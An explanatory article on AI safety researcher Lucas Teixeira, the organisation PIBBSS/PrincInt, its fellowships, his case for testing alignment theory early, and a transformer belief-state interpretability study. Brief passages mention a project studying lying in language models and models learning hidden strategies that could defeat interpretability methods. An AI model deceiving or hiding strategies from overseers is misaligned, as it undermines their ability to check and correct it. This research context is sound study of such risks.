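# Lucas Teixeira on research strategy for foundational AI alignment

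## Lucas Teixeira and the organisation he helps lead

Lucas Teixeira is an AI safety researcher who has led research since 2024 at Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), a non-profit called PIBBSS until about 2025. PrincInt finds scientists in fields such as neuroscience, physics and evolutionary biology and pays them to work on AI safety. Teixeira writes mostly about method. He argues that theories about AI should be tested early in experiments on existing systems, and that basic science should aim at guarantees of safety. He wrote much of his published work with others, and some of the plainest statements of his views are in comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum used by AI safety researchers.

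AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue goals consistent with human values or interests, roughly as Bereska and Gavves (2023) describe it in *Taming Simulators*. This is difficult partly because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network containing a huge number of numerical values called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network predicts text well. When someone types in a sentence, the network turns it into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

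Anyone with access to a model can read its activations from memory, but working out what they represent is much harder. That is the task of interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, not only what it outputs. Researchers differ over how far to take it. The goal of the most ambitious version, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defines it, is to understand fully how neural networks work.

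Foundational, or basic, research aims for a general understanding of AI systems rather than an immediate fix for a fault in one of them. PIBBSS has illustrated this with bridge-building. Early builders worked by trial and error, and many of their bridges fell down. A couple of hundred years later, civil engineers can calculate the chance that a bridge will collapse under a given load. AI has no comparable theory. In a funding appeal on the donation site Manifund, PIBBSS argued that AI needs to make the same progress faster than bridge-building did.

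### From Conjecture to PIBBSS

Teixeira has a background in philosophy, anthropology and computer science. Before PIBBSS he worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, first as an "applied epistemologist". In that role he helped run Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers, and drew on the history and philosophy of science to help researchers who were stuck. His interest in research habits dates from this job. He then became a research engineer on Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's plan for AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. Sid Black, a co-founder of the open-source AI group EleutherAI, supervised him. The engineering experience mattered later because many of the scientists PIBBSS recruits are theorists who have never trained a network.

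His early posts date from 2022 and 2023. In the first, which he finished as an intern at Conjecture, he compared four approaches to inner alignment, the problem of whether a system learns the goal its designers intended during training. He traced much of the disagreement between these approaches to how precise a theory of rational agency can be and whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the inner structure of one.

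He also took part in a seminar on "simulators", an idea from a researcher who writes under the name janus. On this view, a language model is closer to a machine that can play out many characters, some of which have goals, than to an agent with goals of its own. Ten people wrote the first post of the resulting series, and Bereska and Gavves list Teixeira among them, so its contents can't be attributed to him in particular. The second post proposed a "semiotic physics", which treats the text a model produces as the path of a dynamical system. Readers pointed out that the post's two mathematical propositions were wrong as first stated, and Jan K took full responsibility and corrected them in February 2023.

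Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021, and Ammann directed it until the spring of 2024. In *New Executive Team & Board*, she explained that she was leaving to work on the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. By the middle of the year, Dušan Nešić and Teixeira had taken over from her. Nešić continued to run operations, as he had since the autumn of 2022. Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months before the announcement as research manager and collaborator for the longer-term researchers, took charge of research. Ammann moved to a new board with Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Gabriel Weil.

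In September 2025, Teixeira's LessWrong profile gave his title as "Co-Director (Research)". In April 2026 he gave the keynote at PrincInt's workshop on physics and interpretability, according to the organisation's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*. LessWrong also lists *Introducing PIRAMID*, PrincInt's July 2026 announcement of a new research division, under his name.

### The founding idea and the change of name

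The old name, PIBBSS, was short for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems. The founding idea was that fields such as neuroscience, ecology and economics already study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, and some of what they know ought to be useful to people trying to make AI safe. PIBBSS's 2022 call for its first fellowship, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, described the aim as a transfer of knowledge towards building human-aligned AI. PrincInt's website, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, still gives examples of questions to study, such as what we can learn about alignment from developmental biology, or how existing legal frameworks apply to the risks of AI.

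Teixeira reads the organisation's founding mission as an answer to what he calls the problem of epistemic access. The advanced AI systems that most concern alignment researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can study them directly. Researchers can, however, study existing systems, such as brains and markets, as proxies that may share some principles with the future ones. He offers this as his own reading and invites others to disagree. The approach may fail, because a proxy is informative only as far as it resembles the future system, and nobody can check the resemblance in advance.

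PIBBSS has also made a more modest case for recruiting from many fields. In its funding appeal, it pointed out that safe vaccines needed immunology, microbiology and epidemiology together. AI will affect people's thinking, jobs and politics as well as their computers, so machine learning alone is unlikely to cover everything that could go wrong. This argument holds even if brains turn out to be poor models of future AI.

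PIBBSS changed its name to PrincInt some time between early 2025 and the start of 2026. It was still using the old name in January 2025, when it invited applications for that summer's fellowship and added a track on cooperation in AI systems. In May 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended three grants for the fellowship, totalling $1,686,290, and the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* also uses the old name. By January 2026 the organisation was advertising jobs and fellowships as PrincInt, "formerly PIBBSS". The fellowship has kept the old name, so both names are still in use.

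### The fellowship

The summer fellowship is the older of the two main programmes. It pairs researchers, who typically have a doctorate or are close to finishing one, with mentors from AI safety for projects at the intersection of their fields. The first edition, in 2022, ran for ten to twelve weeks. One reason for scepticism beforehand was that people from such distant fields might not commit to alignment. Afterwards, PIBBSS reported preliminary evidence that the fellowship could change participants' careers, and said it needed to get better at reaching the conceptual social sciences and at teaching the technical side of machine learning safety.

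PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its third fellowship, held in 2024, lists twelve fellows, one of them part-time. They spent June to September at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, with a retreat at the start and a symposium at the end. The organisers cut the closing retreat to save money and regretted it. The fellows were more senior than in 2023, and more of their projects dealt with current machine learning systems.

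The projects give a better idea of the programme than its mission statement does:

- Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. He derived further terms in the formula for free energy, the quantity this theory uses to balance a model's fit to the data against its complexity.
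- Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a network's activations into a large number of simpler "features". It would be convenient if the features occurred independently of one another. Clarke found that they do not, and that their patterns of co-occurrence are heavy-tailed.
- Agustín Martinez Suñé combined language models with automated planning software in order to get measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. The fellowship led to a postdoctoral offer, and he has since become a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford.
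- Euan McLean drew up experiments to look for consciousness in language models, and Shaun Raviv, a journalist, spent his time learning the field so that he could write about it.

Six of the eight mentors who answered rated the outcome at least seven out of ten, and eight of nine thought they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. One mentor gave a fellow's work moderate praise, calling it "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". These are small numbers, though, and the mentors had the final say on whom to admit, so they were partly judging their own choices. The same review found that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support after the programme ended. PIBBSS also wanted a better balance of research directions in later cohorts.

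Ryan Kidd of MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, offers a more detached opinion, though he is not entirely neutral because he gave PIBBSS's appeal its minimum funding of $25,000. Commenting under the appeal, he said PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. His examples included the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argued in a 2024 paper for using tort law to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks. Kidd also said that he had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants, and urged it to publish the process and ask for feedback.

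The fellowship has grown since then. For the summer 2026 fellowship, again in London, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. It also announced a first winter edition in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. In the call for applications, PIBBSS planned for about 20 fellows and offered $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and a return flight.

PrincInt counts more than 73 alumni who now work in government, AI safety labs, academia or independent research, including at Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK's AI Security Institute. The figure is less impressive given how many of the fellows it covers. About 50 people had been through the fellowship by 2024, and PrincInt was already citing 73 in early 2026, so the count must include nearly everyone who had finished by then. It also includes people in universities, where many fellows started. The figure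 shows that former fellows find work, but gives little indication of how many would have stayed out of AI safety without the programme.

### The affiliateship, and who gets to choose

PIBBSS launched the affiliateship in January 2024 for established researchers who need support for longer than a summer. PrincInt describes it as six to twelve months of support with a stipend of $6,000 to $10,000 a month. PIBBSS had six affiliates at the time of the Manifund appeal, and estimated that each affiliate cost about $50,000 for six months, compared with $30,000 for an additional fellow for three months.

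PIBBSS also helps its affiliates with engineering. Theorists new to machine learning often lack the skills to run large experiments, so PIBBSS pairs them with research engineers and shows them how to write code that others can reuse. PIBBSS said this had significantly improved Shai's experimental work, and mentioned Teixeira's time at Conjecture as relevant experience. Shai later founded the research organisation Simplex, whose founders wrote a paper with Teixeira on how language models represent what they are predicting. Another early affiliate was Fernando Rosas, a specialist in complex systems with more than 125 published articles. He said he had no idea how to get into the field until he went to a PIBBSS retreat. In a third project, Dombrowski and Corlouer used information theory to study lying in language models, and a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, accepted their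 work in 2024.

The two programmes deliberately choose people differently. When a reader on LessWrong asked whether PIBBSS would admit scientists whose methods looked strange to their contemporaries, Teixeira said that it would, but that the answer depends partly on which programme they apply to. He described the fellowship as designed for higher variance, meaning it can take more chances on unusual people and projects and accepts that some will achieve little. It has the longer admission process, which includes a selection committee, and the mentors make the final decisions.

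Applicants to the 2026 winter call do not need to have a project of their own. They send a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, then work out a project and find a mentor during three stages of interviews.

The affiliateship, as Teixeira was running it at the time, was designed for lower variance and followed more closely his own research tastes and those of the "horizon scanning" team, which scouts for new people and directions. He gave the practical reason that he and the team then have to support the affiliates' work. A manager who does not understand or believe in a project is not much use to it. The drawback is that an outsider whose good idea the staff happen not to like has a better chance with the fellowship.

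Teixeira seems aware of this. Replying to Kidd, who worried that PIBBSS was drifting away from blue-sky research, he wrote that the fellowship is largely a service to the field, and that the organisation's portfolio should not be limited to his own taste and experience. The affiliateship has since become more focused, if anything. From about the start of 2025, PrincInt hired a cohort of affiliates to test candidate research directions, and several of those affiliates now lead PIRAMID, its in-house division for physics-based interpretability.

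## Why he wants theory tested early on existing AI systems

At Conjecture, Teixeira belonged to a three-person team that studied how researchers produce knowledge. In *Methodological Therapy*, Adam Shimi (2022) described the team's plan for helping alignment researchers, which centres on what the team called "cached methodologies". A methodology here is a pattern for how research should go, such as the idea that you have to prove a statement before you can learn whether it is true. It becomes cached when a researcher stops seeing it as a choice. A computer's cache stores old results so they don't have to be worked out again, which saves time until circumstances change and a stored result no longer fits.

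Shimi wrote the post and supplied the overall view. He took the therapy metaphor from Gaston Bachelard, a French philosopher who thought science advances when people uncover assumptions of this sort and reshape them. Shimi credits Teixeira with the focus on interviews and on researchers' actual mental habits. The third member, Daniel Clothiaux, widened the range of alternatives and brought in much of the literature.

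The team interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski and Steve Byrnes, along with colleagues at Conjecture and participants in Refine. It asked them what held up their work and how they spent their time. Many found the same four activities difficult and time-consuming. They mentioned running experiments most often, followed by formalising intuitions, combining separate insights into one coherent picture, and proving theorems.

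Shimi and his colleagues asked whether researchers always need to do these things, rather than the more obvious question of how to help them do so faster. Michael Faraday, for example, worked out the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics, using careful experiments and pictures of lines of force. Someone who believes that you must formalise an idea before you can use it might never try this. Experiments may also have more uses than researchers assume. Scientists use them to refute hypotheses, but also run exploratory experiments to find out what there is to explain.

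One reader objected that every example in the post still used at least one of the four activities. Faraday skipped the mathematics but did experiments. Einstein needed no new experiments for relativity, but he did a great deal of formalising. The reader added that physicists divide the labour, so one person can leave out experiments that somebody else does. Shimi replied that they didn't really disagree. He had meant that people can easily come to treat a valuable activity as something science always requires, when sometimes there is a shortcut or the problem is at a different stage.

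The reader accepted this, but thought it was obvious unless a lot of science is done out of habit. The reader then admitted to working this way at times as a physics PhD student, using a supervisor's method and accepting its assumptions under pressure to publish. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes the kind of habit the team was looking for.

The historical examples support the modest claim that no single activity is always necessary, but they don't show which one a researcher could drop. Shimi warned that replacing a habit without understanding its purpose could slow research down, and he quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the many times armchair reasoning has failed in the past. Another reader suggested trying new methods on newcomers, since a failed attempt would then set back less research. The team was only beginning a trial with Conjecture's interpretability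 researchers and the Refine participants, so the post contains a plan but no results.

### From proxies to quick feedback

By 2024, Teixeira was arguing against a habit in alignment research that he described as "philosophy -> math -> engineering", though he did not call it a cached methodology. He associated it with agent foundations, the study of what an ideally rational agent would be like. Researchers first clear up their confusion about concepts such as "goal" and "agent", then express the concepts in mathematics, and only after that does anyone build or test a system. There is a good reason for working in this order. If the dangerous systems do not exist yet, researchers might draw the wrong lessons from experiments on today's systems, whereas a theorem about all rational agents would also apply to future systems that resemble the agents in the theorem.

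Teixeira starts from the same difficulty and reaches a different conclusion. He made his case in comments, not in an essay, but it can be put as five steps:

1. Researchers cannot observe the advanced AI systems that most concern them.
2. Existing systems can serve as proxies, and studying them can reveal something about the future ones.
3. Current deep learning systems, including large language models, are arguably stronger proxies than the others, but they are still proxies.
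4. In the past, research that produced new concepts has gained from contact with experiment.
5. Theories about AI should therefore get quick feedback from the systems that exist now.

Teixeira's argument starts from the problem of epistemic access. Medical researchers and plant breeders don't face it, because they can try a drug on patients or grow a new crop and weigh the harvest. Ammann, who uses the same term, describes three ways of coping with the problem. Some researchers tinker with current machine learning systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Others reason about idealised agents. The third and less common approach, on which PIBBSS was founded, is to learn from intelligence in nature and society. Teixeira brings this approach closer to tinkering by treating a language model as one more proxy.

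The argument depends mostly on the second step. Ammann defends it with an example from the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon. Electricity from a nuclear plant obeys the same equations as electricity from a coal plant, so someone wiring a house can ignore where the power came from. Similarly, we can learn about an AI system by studying a brain if the two do the same job and their differences don't affect what we want to know. But physicists already had a well-tested theory of electricity, from which they could work out which details to ignore. Nobody has such a theory of intelligence, and finding one is the purpose of the research.

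Ammann suggested a partial safeguard in *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said researchers should always be suspicious of any proxy they use, but can be more confident in a conclusion when several different proxies support it. This helps with errors specific to one system. If brains and language models both show some pattern, it is less likely to be an accident of biology or of the way engineers build networks. But if every existing system has a feature that future AI will lack, all the proxies will be wrong in the same direction.

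Teixeira accepts that language models can mislead. He says that researchers who forget these models are proxies tend to run into a set of associated failures, though he does not list them. PrincInt is more specific in its 2026 announcement of PIRAMID, where it says that a method relying only on today's measurements could stop working if future systems have a different architecture or kind of memory, or keep learning after their initial training. Such a method could also fail after further training or if a model learns hidden strategies. PrincInt thinks a method is more likely to survive these changes if it rests on broad principles of learning and computation. This explains why Teixeira wants theory as well as experiments. Experiments on current models can show that a theory is wrong, but researchers need the theory to draw conclusions about models they don't have yet.

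He raised the same problem on a smaller scale in a comment on Phi-4, a language model whose developers relied heavily on synthetic data (text generated by other AI models). Teixeira suspected that Phi-4 would be brittle outside the area it had learned to imitate, and he thought the published tests were too far from the ability people wanted to know about. He said he would change his mind more readily if he saw results on tests closer to real autonomous work, such as the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench.

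### What feedback does for a theory

Ammann gives the clearest account of why theorists need experiments. She is "pretty bullish on theory", but says that theorists relying on theory alone are badly placed to know where to go next or whether they are making progress. She had seen many theoretical ideas that looked compelling but never led to anything useful. In her view, a good theory should eventually make testable predictions about a real system and let people reliably change that system in the ways they intend. She doesn't think PIBBSS should reject a theory that can't do this yet, but finding a way to test it is then a large part of the work.

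PrincInt gives an example from interpretability. Suppose a theory predicts that a network arranges what it has learned in a clean hierarchy, with general features above more specific ones. Researchers build a tool on that assumption and apply it to a trained network, but the tool finds structure that is spread out and nonlinear. They learn from this about the network and about what their earlier tests missed. With only the theory, they could have kept refining the hierarchy for years. Ammann gives Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics as an example of an idea that PIBBSS helped in this way. Shai and his colleagues tested computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, on small language models.

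There is also a little evidence from training programmes. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a more theoretical programme, whose participants read together about subjects such as natural latents, a proposed account of which concepts different minds will share. The programme had produced no papers, essentially because it had no results yet. The report contrasts this with comparable programmes that do lead to papers, such as PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp. It suggests that most of those papers come from projects with an experimental core, where a participant can form a hypothesis and train a model to test it.

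This comparison only partly fits Teixeira's argument. It shows, unsurprisingly, that a few months is long enough to finish an experiment but often too short to finish a theory. A paper about a small network may also matter less than a theory that took ten years. The comparison does support Ammann's narrower worry that a theorist can work for a long time without any outside sign of whether the work is going well.

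### Darwin, Carnot and Shannon

Adam Scholl, the LessWrong reader who asked whether PIBBSS would admit scientists with strange methods, was questioning the fourth step, about history. He agreed that most of the work that founded new scientific paradigms involved empirical feedback somehow, but he thought the feedback often looked very different from the normal scientific and engineering practice of its day. He found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon saying that their work depended much on "immediate feedback loops with present day" systems. These are important exceptions, since Darwin explained evolution by natural selection, Carnot helped to found thermodynamics, and Shannon founded information theory.

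Teixeira agreed with Scholl that the methods of experiment change as a new paradigm forms, and guessed that they differed mainly over how strange those methods had looked to earlier practitioners. He clarified that he thinks new concepts benefit significantly when a research community values quick feedback from experiment. He said he was no expert on the periods when Carnot and Shannon worked, but would be surprised if they had not benefited from the industrial advances of their time. He rejects the view that, because nobody can experiment on superintelligent AI, researchers must do a long stretch of philosophy before they theorise or test anything.

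This claim is weaker than the one Scholl had attacked, and easier to defend. It is about communities, so it allows for individual theorists who never do experiments, as long as others around them do. It is also only a claim that feedback helps, not that every good theory needs it.

The work of the three scientists supports early testing to different degrees. Carnot studied steam engines, which were in use in 1824, but his main advance was to imagine an ideal engine that nobody could build. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, where sending messages over noisy lines was a practical problem. Both had close contact with existing technology, though neither case shows that the feedback had to be fast.

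Teixeira's reply left out Darwin, the most interesting of the three for this argument. Darwin also had an access problem, because he could not watch natural selection turn one species into another. One of his solutions was to use the breeding of domestic animals and plants as a proxy, since people do the selecting and the results appear within a few generations. *On the Origin of Species* opens with this subject, and Darwin bred pigeons himself. His example is good support for using proxies but much weaker support for working quickly, since he took more than twenty years to publish.

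For a fuller defence of his view of experiment, Teixeira pointed Scholl to three works on scientific practice, without explaining what he took from each:

- *Inventing Temperature*, by Hasok Chang, is about how scientists learned to measure temperature when they had no trustworthy thermometer to check the others against. They had to improve their instruments and their theories together.
- *Exploratory Experiments*, by Friedrich Steinle, covers the early study of electromagnetism by Faraday and André-Marie Ampère, when researchers were experimenting without a settled theory to test.
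- *Representing and Intervening*, by Ian Hacking, argues that experiment has a life of its own and does more than check what theorists have already proposed.

The book on temperature describes the situation closest to interpretability, where researchers also have to build measuring instruments before they have a settled theory of what they are measuring. In the report on its April 2026 workshop, PrincInt says it is betting on physics partly because physicists have repeatedly developed theories and measuring tools at the same time, which is close to what Teixeira had told Scholl. This history makes the bet reasonable, but it can't show that neural networks will turn out to be as orderly as heat.

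### Kidd's worry about the mainstream

The risk of favouring quick experiments is that researchers will choose whatever is quick to test. Ryan Kidd raised a similar concern in 2024, in the comments he published with his grant. He valued PIBBSS because it supported blue-sky research that other institutions neglected. He thought some of this research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment proved much harder than he expected, for example if people could not safely use early AI systems to help align later ones. He was afraid that PIBBSS was moving from unusual, high-variance ideas towards mainstream interpretability. He urged it to "embrace the weird" because he thought the shift would be a mistake, even though it might attract more funding.

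Kidd also valued experiments. In the same comments he praised "connectors", MATS's term for people who link exploratory theory with empirical science and sometimes start whole new lines of research. They are rare and often take years to develop. Kidd thought a programme to train them should ideally last 12 to 24 months, compared with ten weeks at MATS plus an optional four-month extension. His connectors sound very like the researchers Teixeira wants, so they disagreed more about where PIBBSS was heading than about method.

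The worry had some basis. PIBBSS said in a 2024 job advertisement that it had begun putting more resources into identifying, testing and developing specific research bets, particularly since the affiliateship launched. When it later reviewed that year's fellowship, it chose advances in interpretability as its example of strong research output.

Ammann, by then a board member, confirmed that the thinking had changed. After the first two years she "wasn't entirely happy" with PIBBSS's concrete research outputs. She considered why, at first alone and later with Teixeira, and they became increasingly confident that PIBBSS needed to close the gap between theory and practice. PIBBSS changed its strategy accordingly at the start of 2024. She wanted research that still began from ambitious theory and drew on several disciplines, but that could also be tested repeatedly and in meaningful ways.

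Ammann described the niche with a scale of "idea readiness", adapted from the scale engineers use for new technology. An idea at levels one to three is rough. By levels five to seven, it has some initial evidence behind it and can persuade the wider field on its merits. She thought that few places, if any, helped researchers move ideas from the lower levels to the higher ones, and that PIBBSS could. She was happy for 10 to 15 percent of fellows to work on experimental machine learning, partly because they improved the discussions, but above 20 percent she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential.

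One mentor, who works on mainstream interpretability, proposed a similar share of 10 to 20 percent, with about half of those fellows in interpretability. The mentor pointed out that PIBBSS could take people whom more selective programmes might turn away because of their backgrounds, and that these people might bring odd ideas to interpretability too. This is a fair answer to Kidd, because a fashionable field can still have room for unusual approaches.

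Another commenter doubted that blue-sky theory would be much use in the hard cases Kidd had in mind, because even if researchers did good work on agent foundations, AI labs would probably go ahead with easier methods that depend on AI improving gradually. Kidd replied that such theory seemed most useful if AI progress stalled, or if governments halted work on superintelligence while AI systems helped to solve alignment and human experts checked the results. The commenter thought the need for expert checking was the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, though still an uncertain one. It also supports keeping some theorists whose work can't be tested immediately, because somebody would have to understand what the AI systems had produced.

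Teixeira said that blue-sky research, which he defined as work that aims at new concepts without pressure for short-term applications, was still PIBBSS's central focus. That definition leaves room for quick experiments, because a researcher can test a strange idea on a language model without trying to make a product or fix a fault. He also accepted that PIBBSS should sometimes support work he wouldn't choose himself. He saw more reason to do so after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main centre for agent foundations, turned from technical research to policy and public communication.

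Kidd's prediction has partly come true. PrincInt's in-house division now works entirely on interpretability, as Kidd feared, while the fellowship still recruits from many fields. But the division's kind of interpretability has become less mainstream. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now works on more immediate safety problems and measures its progress with experiments on "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for the real problem. The team gave up the ambitious goal partly because it wanted quick feedback. Teixeira wants quick feedback just as much, but he is betting that researchers can get it without giving up that goal.

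## Belief states inside transformers

Teixeira and four co-authors wrote *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024), which Ammann gave as her example of a theory gaining from a test. They asked what a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, must keep track of to predict text. They took an answer from computational mechanics, trained small transformers on artificial data, and found the pattern they expected in the activations.

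Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and was a researcher at Stanford before he turned to AI safety, according to his MATS profile. A Lightspeed Grant funded the start of the project, which he continued as a PIBBSS affiliate. Paul Riechers, who had already published on computational mechanics, was a MATS scholar for part of that time. In an April 2024 LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Shai announced that he and Riechers had funding to start Simplex. That June, Simplex and PIBBSS ran a hackathon on computational mechanics with the research group Apart. Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, introduced Simplex as taking a "physics of information perspective on interpretability".

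Teixeira's own part in the research is unclear. Shai's post lists him as a collaborator and thanks him, among others, for suggestions on the write-up. The 2024 manuscript gives his affiliation as PIBBSS but has no statement of who did what. The order of names doesn't settle it either, since he is third in the manuscript but second in the programme of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference where the group presented a poster in December 2024. It is safest to credit the result to all five authors, though the underlying mathematics is older than the paper.

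### Predicting a machine with hidden states

Researchers first developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It has since become a general theory of what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. One of its results is that data is usually harder to predict than to produce, because the machine producing the data is always in a definite state, but an outside observer has to work out which state that is.

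The machines in the 2024 paper are hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and emits a visible symbol, or token, with each move. What it does next depends only on its current state. The simplest example in the paper is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. It has three states:

- From S0, it emits 0 and moves to S1.
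- From S1, it emits 1 and moves to SR.
- From SR, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0.

Suppose you know all this but start watching at an unknown moment. Your belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Each time you see a token x, you update your belief η to a new belief η′ with a form of Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The final **1** is a column of ones, so multiplying ηT(x) by it adds up the entries of ηT(x). Dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

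Your first belief, in the order (S0, S1, SR), is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Then you see a 1. The machine may have been in S1, which always emits a 1 and leads to SR, or in SR, which emits a 1 half the time and leads to S0. So ηT(1) is (1/6, 0, 1/3). Its entries add up to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If you see another 1, the machine must have just left SR, so it is now in S0. If you see a 0 instead, S0 and S1 are equally likely and your belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

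| Tokens seen | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Chance the next token is 0 | Chance the next two are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An observer who has seen nothing and an observer who has seen a 1 followed by a 0 both think the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But only the first thinks the next two tokens could both be 0. A predictor that treated the two beliefs as the same would predict the next token just as well but do worse on the one after. This is why Shai and his colleagues expected a network trained only to predict the next token to also preserve information about later tokens.

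The mixed-state presentation maps every belief state and the tokens that lead from one to another. It is itself a hidden Markov model whose states are beliefs. Zero-One-Random has three hidden states and seven belief states, and after two or three tokens an observer always knows which hidden state the machine is in.

### Looking for a fractal

If a transformer predicts such data well, its residual stream should contain its belief states. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer carries through its layers for each token position. Each layer reads the list and adds to it, and the network computes its prediction from the final version. "Belief" here means only that a researcher can calculate the right probabilities from these numbers.

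For the main test, the group chose a process called Mess3, which Marzen had defined in earlier work with the physicist James Crutchfield. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90 percent chance of staying in the same state and an 85 percent chance of emitting the token that belongs to the state it ends up in. The data looks dull, as in the example "ABABCAB" from a progress report (Simplex, 2025), but the belief states form a distinctive pattern. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and together the points form an intricate fractal. Shai said they chose Mess3 because finding such a shape would be a demanding test of the theory.

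The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Its input was at most ten tokens long. After training, the researchers recorded its final-layer activations for all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief for each input. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the activations corresponded to the beliefs. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal.

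A regression on 64-dimensional activations could produce the expected shape even if the network didn't represent it, so the controls are important. The fractal lacked detail early in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted to only 20 percent of the data still reproduced the fractal on the other 80 percent. The researchers also shuffled which input belonged to which point of the fractal, and the regression then put every activation in the middle of the triangle. This control is the most convincing, because a method that could draw a fractal from any set of activations would have drawn one here too.

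### Beyond the next token

A reader pointed out under Shai's post that a linear formula converts Mess3's beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so a regression that finds one will also find the other. The Mess3 fractal therefore can't show that the network tracks anything beyond next-token probabilities.

The paper's other main experiment addresses this with the Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between belief states inside the transformer matched the distances predicted by the theory with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. They matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the transformer was distinguishing belief states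 even when they gave the same odds for the next token.

They found these beliefs only when they joined the activations from all the layers, and not in the final layer or any other single layer. Their explanation is reasonable: the final layer only has to produce the next token, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect it. But joining the layers also gives the regression many more numbers to work with, and the paper reports the shuffling and 20 percent controls for Mess3 but not for RRXOR. The RRXOR result matters more for the theory, but the evidence for it is a little less thorough.

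### Objections from readers

One commenter told readers of the post to "dial back" their excitement, arguing that the fractal was largely an artefact of how the authors had plotted the data. The commenter knew of plotting methods that make many ordinary random processes look fractal, and suspected that a similar method had been used to turn the activations into the picture. A direct linear projection from the activations to the picture would settle the matter.

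Shai replied that they had done just that. He first said that the projection also included a constant offset, but later reported that it worked without one. The fractal came from the choice of Mess3, whose correct beliefs have that shape, and the test was whether the activations would have it too. The commenter then withdrew the objection in a note at the top of the original comment. Readers who tried to calculate the fractal themselves at first got a different shape because Shai had left out the parameters. Their pictures matched his after he supplied them.

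Another reader thought the result was true but unsurprising, since any good predictor of this data must somehow contain the right probabilities. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities are laid out so simply that linear regression can find them. One hackathon participant showed that this linear layout isn't logically necessary by hand-building a transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without it. Researchers therefore learned something from the experiment about what training produces.

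The paper acknowledges several limits. Its processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, or even a board game, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress them. The experiments showed only that belief states are present. They did not test whether the network uses them, or whether it contains a circuit that carries out the updates.

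### How a transformer does the updating

The update rule processes tokens one at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A transformer's attention heads instead read from all the earlier tokens at once and add up the results. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how small transformers trained on Mess3 work around this limitation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*.

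They found that attention makes a rough version of the calculation. It starts from the belief of someone who has seen nothing. For each earlier token, it then adds the correction that this token would justify if it were the only one seen:

Pr(state now) + sum over earlier tokens of [Pr(state now | that token) − Pr(state now)]

Older tokens get less weight. If x is the chance that Mess3 moves to any particular other state, the weight of a token n steps back is roughly (1 − 3x)ⁿ. When x is 0.15, each step back multiplies the weight by about 0.55. Adding up separate corrections only approximates Bayes' rule, so after the attention step the activations form a different fractal from the correct one. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, bends this shape into nearly the right one.

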